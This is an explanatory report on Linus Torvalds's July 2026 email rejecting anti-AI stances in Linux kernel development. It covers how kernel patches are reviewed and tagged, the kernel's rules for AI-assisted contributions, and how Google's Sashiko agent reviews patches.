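# Linus Torvalds's July 2026 email on AI in Linux kernel development

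## How Linux kernel code is written, reviewed and merged

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system and manages a computer's hardware and memory for all the other programs. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote on one of the project's mailing lists on July 14, 2026 that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects", and that people who had a problem with that could fork the kernel (copy its code and develop it separately) or walk away. He was ending an argument about Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes. Tom's Hardware reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (2026) that the developer Laurent Pinchart wanted someone to vet Sashiko's comments before they were sent to the developers who wrote the changes. Roman Gushchin of Google, one of Sashiko's creators, replied that this would undermine the tool.

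The dispute was over who would have to spend time on the vetting. Following a single change from its author's mailbox to a finished release helps explain why kernel developers care so much about this.

### From an email to a release

A developer proposes a change by emailing a patch to a public mailing list. The patch is a plain-text message that explains the change, then shows which lines of code to remove and which to add. The general list, linux-kernel, can carry 500 messages a day, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, whose figures date from 2020 or earlier, and nobody tries to follow all of it. Most subsystems, the parts into which developers divide the kernel, have their own list. For example, the networking list is netdev, and the list for cameras, television tuners and video codecs is linux-media, where Torvalds sent his July email.

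The media developers document their procedure in the Linux kernel documentation's *Media Subsystem Profile*. Every change goes to the mailing list first. Patchwork, a web tool that watches the list, creates an entry for each patch with its submitter, the maintainer in charge of it, the results of automatic checks and a state. "Changes Requested" means that the author must send a new version; when it arrives, the old one becomes "Superseded". A maintainer who rejects a patch must email the author with the reasons. LinuxTV's *Linux Media kernel patches*, the subsystem's public Patchwork page, showed 1,459 patches in need of action in a 2024 snapshot. The July 2026 argument grew out of a discussion about connecting Patchwork to Sashiko, according to the Russian-language report *Линус Торвальдс предложил противникам использования ИИ форкнуть Linux или уйти* (2026).

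Anyone on the list can reply to a patch, normally by quoting the code and commenting below the relevant line. The author defends or fixes the code, then posts a second version. Small fixes can get through quickly, while large or controversial changes sometimes take years. In the media subsystem, a patch should not go forward while anyone's feedback remains unresolved, so even a mistaken comment needs an answer.

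Linux-media already runs bots that check incoming patches for errors. When a bot emails a complaint, the author must either fix the fault or explain why the reported problem is not real. Pinchart worried that Sashiko's AI reviews would also leave authors to sort real problems from false ones, and thought that maintainers who wanted the reviews should do the sorting first.

A maintainer is a developer who reviews and accepts patches for one part of the kernel. The media subsystem has layers of maintainers. Some look after single drivers (the code that operates a particular device), some look after frameworks that many drivers share, and a few look after the whole subsystem. Pinchart is a media maintainer, and an older version of the *Media Subsystem Profile* lists him for media controller drivers. Once the reviewers have no more objections, the patch goes into the subsystem's own copy of the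 kernel source, called its tree. Some media maintainers are allowed to add the patch themselves. Others send a subsystem maintainer a pull request, which is a request to merge a batch of patches.

Only Torvalds can merge code into the mainline, the official kernel, but he cannot read all of it. For version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he chose 112 of more than 9,500 patches himself; the rest came through subsystem maintainers, who in turn relied on the maintainers below them. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust. Torvalds can withhold that trust, and he has threatened to do so with the media subsystem. In *mainline build failure due to cf21f328fcaf* (Torvalds, 2023), an email about a media driver that had broken the build, he wrote that he would not pull from a tree where simple bugs might wait six weeks for a fix.

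Each development cycle opens with a merge window of about two weeks, during which Torvalds takes nearly all the new features into the mainline kernel. The window for 7.1 opened on April 12, 2026, the day 7.0 came out, and four days later he had pulled 3,855 changes, as Corbet reported in *The first half of the 7.1 merge window* (2026) for LWN, a news site that covers kernel development. Before a window opens, most of the changes should have spent time in linux-next, a preview tree in which developers look for conflicts between subsystems.

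When the window closes, Torvalds publishes the first release candidate, or rc1, a test version of the next kernel. From then on, the mainline should receive only fixes. A new candidate follows about once a week until he judges the kernel stable enough, usually between rc6 and rc9. Version 7.3 followed this pattern, with rc1 appearing at the end of August 2026 (sk, *Linux Kernel 7.3 RC1 is Officially Released*, 2026) and the finished kernel on October 18 (Vaughan-Nichols, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*, 2026). A separate stable team then carries important fixes back into kernels that people are already running.

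### The tags on a patch

The explanation of a patch is followed by tags, which are lines in a fixed format. Every patch needs at least a Signed-off-by tag, which gives a name and an email address. By adding this tag, a person agrees to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short text in the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*. The signer states that they wrote the code, based it on earlier work under a suitable open-source licence, or received it from someone who certified the same, and that they may submit it under the licence indicated in the file. They also accept that the contribution and their sign-off stay on the public record. A sign-off concerns the right to submit the code and does not promise that the code works. Maintainers who pass the patch up the chain add their own sign-offs, so the finished commit (the change as recorded in the source history) shows who handled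 it.

Reviewed-by comes closer to such a promise. The reviewer agrees to a "Reviewer's statement of oversight", stating that they have carried out a technical review, have raised any concerns with the author and are satisfied with the answers, and believe the change is worthwhile and has no known problems that should keep it out of the kernel. They do not guarantee that it will work in every situation. Tested-by means only that the person ran the patch successfully in some environment.

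The Fixes tag identifies the commit that introduced the bug, which lets the stable team work out which older kernels have the same fault. In the media subsystem, an author whose fix belongs in those kernels also copies the stable list. If someone reported the bug publicly on linux-media, the patch needs a Reported-by line for that person and a Closes line.

An ordinary reply to a patch does not carry this formal weight. Sashiko's output counts as an ordinary reply, since the system only comments on patches and takes no action by itself. Pinchart and Gushchin could therefore disagree about who should read the comments first without disagreeing about who vouches for the code.

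### The licence and the right to fork

The Linux kernel is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), and the kernel documentation's *Introduction* requires contributors to make their code available under a GPL-compatible licence. GPLv2 lets anyone run, study, change and distribute the kernel, but sets conditions on distributing it. A company that ships a phone with a modified kernel must give its customers the same rights it received, keep the copyright notices, and supply the source code or a written offer of it. If a company modifies the kernel for its own servers and never distributes the result, it does not have to share its changes.

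Forking the kernel legally requires no permission, and neither Torvalds nor the thousands of people who still own the copyright in the parts they wrote could refuse it. A fork's developers get the code on the same terms as everyone else, so they cannot later make it proprietary. They may keep copying patches from the mainline, and the mainline may copy theirs. The licence does not cover the name "Linux", which is Torvalds's registered trademark.

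Android and most Linux distributions ship modified kernels, which are forks in a loose sense, but they keep resynchronising them with the mainline. Torvalds was referring to a split from the mainline project. Whether enough developers would follow such a split is a practical question that the licence does not settle.

### Three uses of AI

Most of the AI in this dispute consists of large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. An agent is an LLM inside software that lets it work in steps. It can open a file, run a search or a test, and use the result to choose its next step. Sashiko is an agent.

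The word "AI" can also cover older tools. Ted Ts'o, a veteran kernel developer, pointed out in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026) that neural networks have helped pick bug fixes for the stable kernels since as early as 2018. He argued that supporters of a strict ban on code from AI-assisted tools would have to go back to the kernel in Debian 8, a Linux distribution from 2015.

Even among LLMs, the debate often runs together three uses that put the work on different people.

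Developers can submit patches that an LLM has drafted, wholly or in part, and reviewers have to read them. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains networking, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches in his subsystem's development stream for Linux 7.3 (216 to 324 patches) looked like "AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications", Vaughan-Nichols reports.

An LLM can also review code that somebody else has written, as Sashiko does. It produces a list of possible faults for a person to consider, and none of its output has to enter the kernel. Real faults on the list help the author avoid a bug, but false positives waste the time of the author or the maintainer, depending on who reads the list first.

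Finally, people use LLMs to search for bugs in code that has been in the kernel for years. They then send bug reports, often confidentially to the kernel's security list, and the few developers who read that list have to handle them. In May 2026 Torvalds complained that a flood of such reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable", as GamingOnLinux reported in *linux head says ai tools are great* (2026).

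In practice one use leads to another, as when someone's model finds an old bug and drafts a patch, which Sashiko then reviews. But an objection to one use does not necessarily apply to another. Concerns about the copyright in machine-written code, for instance, are barely relevant to a review comment that contains no code. Press coverage did not always distinguish between the uses. Tom's Hardware began its article on the July email, which was about a reviewing tool, with projects that restrict or ban AI-written contributions.

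### Why reviewers' time is scarce

Version 7.3 contained 18,765 commits, excluding those that only merge other people's work, from 3,021 developers, 807 of whom had never contributed to the kernel before. Both totals were records. Eight months earlier, *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counted 14,344 commits from 2,141 developers, including 333 newcomers. Between the two releases, the number of commits rose by 31 percent and the number of developers by 41 percent, while the number of newcomers more than doubled.

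AI accounts for some of this growth, though it is hard to say how much. Vaughan-Nichols attributes the size of 7.3 to AI-related fixes and cleanup, and to an enormous set of hardware definitions for AMD graphics chips. The definitions and their accompanying code made up about a third of the rc1 patch, but files like these add many lines in few commits, so they probably explain little of the rise in commits. Torvalds thought that without them the merge window looked "pretty normal". The next merge window was larger still. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) repeats a count of 19,671 commits before 7.4-rc1 and attributes the size to AI in its headline. According to Rudra's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (2026), Torvalds was less sure, and thought developers may also have hurried to get their work in because they expect 7.4 to receive long-term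 support.

More patches need more review, but the number of reviewers does not grow with the number of authors. A newcomer can write a useful fix in their first week, with or without an LLM, but judging someone else's fix takes knowledge of the surrounding code and the hardware that people acquire over years. Most maintainers also have day jobs. Kicinski tracks this imbalance in networking. The "review score" in Kicinski (2026), *netdev development stats for 7.1*, is roughly the number of patches a participant has reviewed minus the number they have posted. Someone who sends ten patches and reviews none scores about minus ten.

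The media subsystem ran into this limit well before LLMs mattered. In the 2023 email, Torvalds attributed its slow fixes to a lack of maintainers' time and suggested that the people who depended on the code should help. By January 2026, Verkuil (2026), in *docs*, had posted a series to the list documenting the media developers' arrangement, in which several maintainers can merge patches. The networking maintainers use several LLMs to help with review, but during the 7.3 cycle Kicinski still described his team as "completely overwhelmed" and added that "the LLMs can only do so much."

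Gushchin based his answer to Pinchart on this shortage. He argued that Sashiko was meant to relieve overworked maintainers and could hardly do so if they had to confirm each of its findings by hand. Pinchart's proposal would have saved authors time, and many people who write linux-media patches also review them.

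## Torvalds's view of AI and the kernel's first AI rules, 2018 to early 2026

Kernel developers had been using machine learning for more than eight years when Pinchart and Gushchin argued in July 2026 about who should check Sashiko's comments, but their written rules for AI-assisted patches were only five months old. Torvalds had pressed for those rules to treat AI as an ordinary tool, and by then he thought much better of AI than he had in 2024.

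### Torvalds on AI, 2023 to January 2026

Torvalds avoids prepared talks and instead takes questions on stage from Dirk Hohndel at the Open Source Summits, conferences of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. In Japan in December 2023, Hohndel asked whether he would ever see AI-written code submitted to the kernel. Torvalds guessed that it might already be happening on a small scale, according to It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* (2026). He wasn't much worried about models making things up, since people already put plenty of bugs into the kernel without their help. In Seattle four months later, he joked that a model might replace him and suggested waiting a decade before drawing conclusions.

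His best-known remark about AI, that the industry is "90% marketing and 10% reality", comes from an interview in Vienna that circulated in October 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds reckons AI is '90% marketing and 10% reality'*, 2024). TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds slams AI as '90% marketing and 10% reality'* reports that he also called AI "really interesting" and expected it to change the world, but planned to ignore it for the time being. He thought AI's real uses would take another five years to become clear, according to a post that TechSpot reproduced.

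By November 2025, Torvalds had praised vibe coding, or having an AI write a program from a plain-language description without studying the code closely. He told an audience in South Korea that it was a great way for newcomers to get excited about computers. But he added that it might be "a horrible, horrible idea from a maintenance standpoint" for anyone making a product, Gizmodo reported.

In Tokyo the next month, Torvalds made a similar distinction about the kernel. He told Hohndel that LLMs were not all that interesting for writing kernel code but were more interesting for maintaining it. Several companies were using them to check patches, and he hoped such tools would become an important part of kernel development. He still hated the hype. *Episode 29 of the Dirk and Linus show* (Corbet, 2025) reports that he credited compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions,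 with making development a thousand times faster, and thought machine learning might add another factor of ten. In July 2026 he admitted that the tenfold figure was a guess.

On December 10, 2025, at the Maintainers Summit, a small annual meeting of senior kernel developers, Torvalds described a demonstration that had impressed him. Andrew Morton, a veteran maintainer, had shown an AI review of a patch that Torvalds had also criticised. It contained all of Torvalds's objections and a few more, and he called it "stunning", according to LWN's account in *Leading items* (2025). A single patch is weak evidence, especially if Morton picked it because the review was good, and LWN does not say whether the additional objections were correct.

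Other developers at the meeting had tried AI review on more patches. Alexei Starovoitov of Meta said that the company's automated tools produced good reviews about 60 percent of the time and reviews with some good points another 20 percent, and that fewer than 20 percent of the comments were false positives. Jens Axboe had given three people a five-line patch with a known bug, a reversed condition in a test. None of them noticed it, but the AI tool did. These were informal reports from people who liked the tools, but they concerned real kernel patches.

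In January 2026 Torvalds published AudioNoise, a hobby program that imitates guitar pedal effects such as echo and phaser. He wrote the sound processing in C, the kernel's main language, to teach himself basic digital signal processing. The program also needed a Python tool to draw the sound waves. He knew little Python and began by searching for examples and copying them, then "cut out the middle-man -- me" and had Google's Antigravity write the visualizer. Willison's *9 posts tagged "linus-torvalds"* reproduces this account from the project's notes. heise's *Linus Torvalds becomes a Python Vibe Coder* points out that he did not use the AI on the kernel or on Git, the version-control system he also created.

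It's FOSS describes this record as a change of mind. Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, says that Torvalds has consistently regarded AI as no different from any other tool, but the statements Brown opens with date from November 2025, after the remarks that look most dismissive. The It's FOSS comparison also has a weakness, because it sets a 2024 jibe about the AI industry against 2026 judgements of particular tools, and Torvalds never stopped complaining about the marketing.

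Torvalds's estimate of what the tools could already do changed, and this seems mostly to have been because the tools improved. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Sasha Levin, who works on the stable kernels and is an enthusiast for LLMs, still considered them too expensive for checking patches before merging. Six months later Starovoitov was reporting on that use. Torvalds gave a similar explanation in July 2026, when he wrote that AI may not have been so clearly useful "even just a year ago". He did get the timing wrong, as the five years he had expected turned out to be less than two. His low opinion of AI in 2024 probably did not rest on much experience, because he had chosen to ignore it.

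### Machine learning and the stable kernels

Kernel developers first used machine learning to find bug fixes that the stable kernels were missing. The stable team relies on authors and maintainers to mark such fixes, but people forget, and in some subsystems no one marks them. Levin, then at Microsoft, used a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to find the unmarked fixes. It compared patches missing from the stable kernels with patches the team had already accepted.

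In March 2018 the maintainer Darren Hart asked why the tool had selected a patch that made Wi-Fi work on an Asus laptop. Levin (2018) replied in *platform/x86* that the network used measurements of the code, the files changed, the people involved and the words in the description. It used the 10,000 most common words and how likely each was to appear in a bug fix. The Asus patch had "quirk" (a workaround for particular hardware) in its subject line, and "fix" and "problem" in its description. It was also very small, and it changed a file that consisted mostly of quirks.

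The network also made mistakes. It selected too many patches that described new hardware to the kernel, because the stable team often accepts those. Some older kernels lacked the code to run the hardware, and compiling them did not reveal the problem. Levin therefore read every selection before sending it out. Hart suggested also running the tool on newly submitted patches to alert authors when a tag seemed to be missing, and Levin was already considering a bot that would do this by email.

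By June 2025 LLMs had taken over the selection. Levin said the stable maintainers had to look at about 100 patches a day, of which perhaps five or ten were suitable. The newer tool turns every past commit into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to look for old fixes that resemble the new patch. Several LLMs then vote on the patch, and if enough approve, it goes to a person who decides. The tool handles only code that somebody else has already written and signed off.

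### The 2025 dispute over disclosure

Levin also said in his June 2025 talk that an LLM had written an entire patch, including its description, that Linux 6.15 included under his name. He had reviewed and tested it. The patch moved a lookup table with 128 slots to a newer interface, which takes the size as an exponent of 2, so the model replaced 128 with 7 (2⁷ = 128) and removed a step that the new interface made unnecessary. The maintainer who accepted the patch had not known that an LLM wrote it. When someone asked about the licensing of such code, Levin said he had not really thought about it.

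*On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes two proposals that followed that summer. David Alan Gilbert wanted a Generated-by tag on any patch made with a tool, including long-established ones such as Coccinelle, which rewrites code according to a pattern. Levin preferred the existing Co-developed-by tag, which normally names a human co-author and requires a Signed-off-by from that person. His version did not require a sign-off from the LLM, because an LLM cannot certify anything. David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev favored a new tag, Assisted-by, which would record the model's help without making it a co-author.

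Not everyone wanted a permanent tag. Ryabitsev had also argued that the information belonged in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Kicinski said the information mattered only during review and that putting it in the permanent record was "just free advertising" for the tools. Most of the others wanted a record in the patch itself. Kees Cook changed his mind in favor of one because someone might one day need to find every patch a given tool had produced. Steven Rostedt hoped to spot patterns in the bugs a tool introduced. Pinchart, who would object to unchecked Sashiko reviews a year later, thought formal tags would help with tracing copyright problems.

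They also had to decide how much AI help would require disclosure. Levin asked whether a developer would have to disclose code completion, in which an editor suggests the rest of a line. Rostedt proposed requiring disclosure whenever an AI had created "any algorithm".

Some developers thought all this was premature. Levin had also posted configuration files for AI assistants, and Vlastimil Babka and Lorenzo Stoakes thought these would look like an official welcome. They wanted the project to decide first whether it would accept LLM-written patches. Hildenbrand expected to get patches from contributors who could not explain them and would just pass his questions to the model. He pointed to QEMU, an emulator project that essentially bans LLM-written contributions. Cook replied that a ban would be unenforceable, and Mark Brown worried that people would use the tools in secret whatever the project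 decided.

On copyright, Levin cited the Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development*, which he said the kernel was implicitly following. Under it, contributors check that the AI tool's terms of use do not conflict with the project's licence. If the output includes someone else's copyrighted material, they also confirm that they have permission to use it. Michal Hocko asked how a maintainer could know whether a contributor had done so, and Levin pointed to the Signed-off-by tag. The tag establishes who is responsible but does not help detect copied code, and Corbet observed that submitters are unlikely to be better at judging that than maintainers.

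In November the Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, offered a more detailed answer. Its draft, which Dave Hansen of Intel posted as *[PATCH] [v2] Documentation* (Hansen, 2025), exempted spelling corrections, simple completion, variable renaming and reformatting. It applied when a tool had created "a meaningful amount of content", such as a new function from a chatbot or a patch description that an AI had written or translated. Contributors were to name the tool, say which parts it had affected and include short prompts in full.

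The draft also allowed maintainers to reject tool-made patches outright. NeilBrown, a longtime kernel developer, objected that this would tempt people to hide their use of tools. Hansen agreed that it might tempt unscrupulous people, but said the document was not written for them.

Torvalds thought the rules should not single out AI. Torvalds (2025) wrote on November 10 that developers who make a mechanical change with a script already include the script in the description, and should do the same with a prompt. Mike Rapoport answered that AI could generate large quantities of code from scratch, which Torvalds called "a change in degree". Anvin (2025) quoted this exchange and objected on copyright grounds. Torvalds replied that copyright was always an issue, and that the kernel contained several million lines of AMD graphics definitions that must have come from a generator, for which the project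 had asked for only the usual sign-off.

The AMD comparison works for ownership, because AMD presumably has the rights to descriptions of its own chips. It is less convincing for an LLM trained on other people's code, because the person signing off may not know what the model has reproduced.

### The Maintainers Summit

Levin opened the AI session at the December 2025 summit by listing the points on which he saw agreement. A human must be accountable for every patch, and purely machine-generated patches are not welcome. Maintainers may decide whether to accept machine-generated work, and people should disclose their tools in some way.

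Rostedt still worried that a court might decide years later that a model infringed copyright, and that the kernel would then have to remove the code the model had written. Graphics maintainer Dave Airlie thought that any copyrighted code an LLM put into a patch had probably come from the kernel in the first place. Torvalds considered these worries hypothetical because so few people were writing kernel code with LLMs. About four developers in the room raised their hands when Christian Brauner asked who was doing so. Torvalds wanted to talk about code review, which had been in short supply for years. He said the project would need automated review to keep up once LLMs were producing kernel code in quantity.

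Several people worried about relying on proprietary services. Shuah Khan pointed out that not all developers would have access to them, and Ryabitsev had found them far too expensive. LWN's reporter recalled that the kernel project had abruptly lost BitKeeper, a proprietary version-control system, 20 years earlier. Torvalds called this a "non-argument". He said that if the tools disappeared, the project would be back where it was, and until then it might as well benefit from the industry's willingness to waste billions. But Starovoitov, who spoke after him, said that a recent three-day outage of his subsystem's AI reviews "felt devastating", which suggests that developers who have reorganised their work around a tool would not go straight back to the old way without it.

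Torvalds saw no need for a special tag to disclose AI use and told the group it was overthinking the problem. He wanted the community to encourage disclosure without hard rules about its form. Ted Ts'o noted that people could lie. Levin said that the models, at least, would follow an instruction in the documentation. He promised to write one asking them to add an Assisted-by tag, but would not try to enforce it.

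### The argument over "AI slop"

On January 6, 2026, Hansen posted a new version of the guidelines, *[PATCH] [v3] Documentation* (Hansen, 2026). Stoakes, a memory-management developer at Oracle, thought it missed the main danger. He argued that people with little or no expertise had never before been able to send a complete series of patches, and that maintainers were already seeing more "slop", meaning careless AI-generated submissions. His own subsystem was especially exposed because it merges patches unless someone objects. He asked for a plain statement that LLMs make such submissions possible, and for permission for maintainers to reject suspected slop out of hand. Hansen replied that the existing rules were working for now but conceded that this might change any day.

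Torvalds (2026) joined the discussion on January 7. He saw "zero point" in talking about slop, because the people who send it will not label it. He wrote that documentation is for "good actors", and he did not want the kernel's documentation to support either predictions of disaster from AI or predictions that it will revolutionize software engineering. He called AI "just a tool" to stay out of that argument.

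Stoakes (2026) answered the next day. He wanted something maintainers could cite when they rejected patches. He also wanted to stop the press from announcing that the kernel now accepted AI patches, because he expected such coverage to bring in more of them. PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* quotes both reasons.

Torvalds was right that a disclosure rule will not catch people who ignore it. But his email did not address Stoakes's first reason. A maintainer can point to a written rule whether or not the submitter was honest, which saves arguing each case from the beginning. In April, It's FOSS ran the headline *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). It is hard to tell whether headlines like this attracted any patches, because the tools were improving at the same time.

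### The coding-assistants document

Levin had meanwhile kept his promise. His first attempt, *[PATCH] README* (Levin, 2025), put instructions for AI tools in the file that introduces newcomers to the kernel source. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, feared that the instructions would grow to dominate a file meant for humans, and suggested a separate one. Levin posted the separate file as *[PATCH] v2 docs* (Levin, 2025). Corbet said he would apply the patch if nobody objected strongly, and nobody did.

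The commit is dated December 23, 2025, in the kernel repository's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*. Torvalds merged it on February 10, 2026, and it was released in Linux 7.0 in April. The same pull request added a separate document for people who use generative tools, the subject of Hansen's drafts.

The text in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* is short. AI tools must follow the same development process, coding style and submission rules as everyone else. Its more specific requirements are these:

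- The human submitter reviews all AI-generated code, makes sure that it meets the licensing requirements and takes full responsibility for the contribution.
- All code must be compatible with GPL-2.0-only, meaning version 2 of the licence without the option of a later version, and must carry the right SPDX identifier, a standard label that states a file's licence.
- An AI agent must not add a Signed-off-by tag, because only a human can legally certify the Developer's Certificate of Origin. The submitter adds their own.
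- A contribution made with AI help should include an Assisted-by tag with the name of the AI tool, a colon and the model version. Any specialised analysis tools come after that. Ordinary tools such as editors, compilers and Git do not belong in the list.

The document gives this sample line:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

Here Claude is the AI tool, claude-3-opus is the model, and Coccinelle and Sparse are older programs that analyse C code. Brauner later had the tag shortened to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026), objecting, as Kicinski had, that the longer tag was free advertising.

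Every patch needs a Signed-off-by and an AI may not supply one, so the rules keep out patches that no person will take responsibility for. They cannot show whether that person has read the code. It is also not entirely clear whether disclosure is mandatory. The document says that contributions "should" include the tag, in line with the summit's dislike of hard rules. But by about the end of March 2026, Corbet, in *[PATCH] docs*, was writing "We now require disclosure" when he proposed mentioning it in the main guide for submitting patches.

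Torvalds wanted to keep AI statements out of the documentation, but this document has AI in its title. It does not, however, take a position on whether the technology is any good, which was his concern. It deals only with contributions to the kernel and does not cover who should check AI-written review comments before a developer receives them.

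## Sashiko, the AI system that reviews kernel patches

When Linux 7.0 came out with these rules in April 2026, Sashiko had been reviewing every patch sent to the linux-kernel list for nearly a month. Gushchin announced the system on March 17 in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026). He and his colleagues at Google had worked on it for several months. Google had also used it internally, where Gushchin said it had found many real problems, according to *Sashiko*, an article for The Register (Speed, 2026). The name is Japanese for a decorative stitch that reinforces worn cloth.

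### Origin, ownership and funding

Sashiko grew out of a set of prompts (written instructions for an LLM) that kernel developer Chris Mason started. LWN covered the prompts in October 2025, according to its later notice *The Sashiko patch-review system*. Developers could already run them through a model such as Claude. Gushchin's team added a program that fetches patches automatically and puts each one through a fixed series of checks. They wrote the program in Rust, mostly using Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, so AI probably wrote much of its code.

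Gushchin and Brewer (2026) write in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that Sashiko was built because, in their view, large open-source projects have always been short of review rather than new code. Torvalds made the same point at the December summit.

Google transferred Sashiko to the Linux Foundation under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code. Google still pays for the computers and LLM use behind the public service, according to Sashiko's "About" page. Anyone who runs a separate copy pays for these themselves.

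Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, pointed out that this open-source system depended on a proprietary model, Gemini. He expected Google's generosity to end at some point, and hoped that developers would still be able to do their own reviews when it did. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that Kicinski later announced a budget for using Meta's LLMs on patches, in August 2026.

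### From the mailing list to the report

Sashiko monitors the mailing lists through lore.kernel.org, the public archive of kernel email. When a patch arrives, Sashiko applies it to a copy of the kernel source and sends it to an LLM with review instructions. The LLM can also look up other files and earlier commits. It needs them because a patch shows only a few lines around each change, while a bug may lie in how the change affects code elsewhere.

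Ian Rogers, who helped the team and posts as irogers, gave the example of finding which locks a function's callers hold. (A lock stops two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once.) He wrote that most tools of this kind fall back on searching the text, but Sashiko can also use semcode, an index that lists a function's callers. Another participant in the thread, asb, suggested letting the LLM build the patched kernel and test suspected bugs. In March 2026 Sashiko gave the LLM only a few tools, so the findings came from reading code.

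The documentation for an early version, Sashiko 0.1.6, describes nine stages. They make the LLM look at the same patch from different angles, as a team of specialists might:

1. The first stage considers the purpose of the change. It looks for design flaws and for anything that would break the interface between the kernel and other programs.
2. Next comes a comparison of the code with the author's description, to find missing pieces and side effects that the author did not mention.
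3. The third stage traces the order in which the code runs, including what happens after an error. Typical faults are a missing check on a function's result, or a loop that runs once too often.
4. Stage 4 covers memory and other resources. It looks for memory that the code never frees, frees twice, or continues to use after freeing it (a "use-after-free").
5. Locking and timing have their own stage, since many tasks run in the kernel at once. One possible fault is a deadlock, in which two tasks wait for each other forever.
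6. A security audit looks for ways to read or write beyond the end of a buffer, and for leaks of leftover data from memory.
7. Stage 7 is for drivers and other hardware code. It checks, for instance, whether the code uses the device's registers correctly.
8. The verification stage combines the concerns from the first seven, removes duplicates, tries to prove or disprove each one, and estimates its severity.
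9. Finally, the LLM turns the surviving findings into a polite email in the list's usual reply format.

Suppose a patch to a camera driver takes a lock, allocates a buffer, and returns early if the camera does not respond. Stage 3 might report that the early return skips the cleanup code, stage 4 that nothing frees the buffer, and stage 5 that nothing releases the lock. Stage 8 then looks for code that would disprove these reports. If the function that called the driver always frees the buffer after an error, the system should drop the report of a leak. The lock report stays unless other code releases the lock.

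This verification is still an LLM's argument about the code, not a computer-checked proof, so a model that misread the calling function in stage 4 can make the same mistake in stage 8.

At first developers could read the results only on Sashiko's website. Gushchin planned to send them by email too, but promised on March 18 not to enable public emails for a subsystem without a consensus among its maintainers. The maintainers could choose to send reviews to the patch's author alone, to maintainers, to volunteers or to everyone. Gushchin later wrote that every email policy in use had come from maintainers.

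The list for KVM, the kernel's virtual-machine code, opted in to Sashiko's email reviews on May 22. Christopherson (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Email reviews from Sashiko enabled for kvm@*, explained that reviews would go to the patch author, with a copy to the list. Authors did not have to answer the bot unless a maintainer said otherwise, though they would probably have to fix any real flaw it found. Limiting the recipients avoids unwanted email but, as came up in a discussion of the bot's Cc list, most people copied on the original patch do not see the review, so they may report the same bug again.

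### Prompts for individual subsystems

Sashiko adds prompts for particular subsystems because a general prompt cannot cover every convention of networking or memory management. Gushchin asked maintainers for short lists of things to check, especially concepts that are hard to grasp from the code. He thought lengthy documentation might make the reviews worse. At launch, only some subsystems had good prompts.

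Prompts can also warn the LLM about its common mistakes. Mason's collection includes a false-positive guide with a section on "use-after-free confusion". Lucie / minute (2026), who was dealing with kernel bugs on a particular chip, linked to it in a post calling the method "really sketchy". For BPF, the subsystem that runs small programs inside the kernel, Mason read people's replies to AI reviews and adjusted the prompts by hand. Gushchin wanted to repeat this work for every other subsystem and asked developers for feedback.

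Adjusting the prompts means trading false positives against missed bugs. Gushchin believed that Mason's prompts were at first weighted so heavily towards avoiding false positives that they missed real problems. Stoakes, who had seen results from both systems, found Sashiko much noisier than Mason's prompts run through Claude, but he still planned to fix bugs it had found in his own patches. The two systems also used different models and review stages, so his comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the prompts. Gushchin called the whole arrangement "very fragile". He and Mason used different models and tools and could barely test each other's setups.

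### Models and the cost of a review

The public service launched with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Version 0.1.6 also worked with Anthropic's Claude models and, through Amazon's Bedrock service, with others such as Llama. In the thread with Rogers, asb described trying Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on Sashiko's smallest set of test bugs. Early results were promising, but the model had trouble with the required output format. If Google withdrew, the kernel developers could probably continue with another model, but somebody would have to pay for the computing.

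LLMs read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) reproduces the token count for the review of one patch, which had a single, high-severity finding. The review used 1,795,946 input tokens and produced 2,506 output tokens, a ratio of about 717 to 1.

The patch was only a small part of that input. An agent normally sends the whole conversation again each time it requests another file, so the same text counts many times. Providers can store repeated text and charge less for it, and Sashiko supports this for Claude.

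In an independent test in October 2026, Zhou, Yu and colleagues ran Sashiko with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and paid an average of about ten cents a review (*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*). At that rate, reviewing each of the 18,765 commits in Linux 7.3 once would cost roughly $1,900. The public service must cost more, because developers post several versions of a patch and many patches never reach the kernel. A more expensive model could multiply the cost. Even so, the estimate suggests that other companies could afford to replace Google as the funder, which makes Corbet's worry about funding less pressing than his worry about lost skills.

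### What later versions changed

By Sashiko 0.2.1, the developers had split the old verification stage into three, which raised the total from nine stages to eleven. The first seven stayed the same. Stage 8 now only merges duplicate and overlapping concerns. Stage 9 compares the merged concerns with those the LLM considered and dismissed, and keeps only the ones that survive a check against the code. In the camera example, one stage might report the leak even though another had noticed that the caller frees the buffer. Stage 10 tests the remaining concerns and estimates their severity, and stage 11 writes the report.

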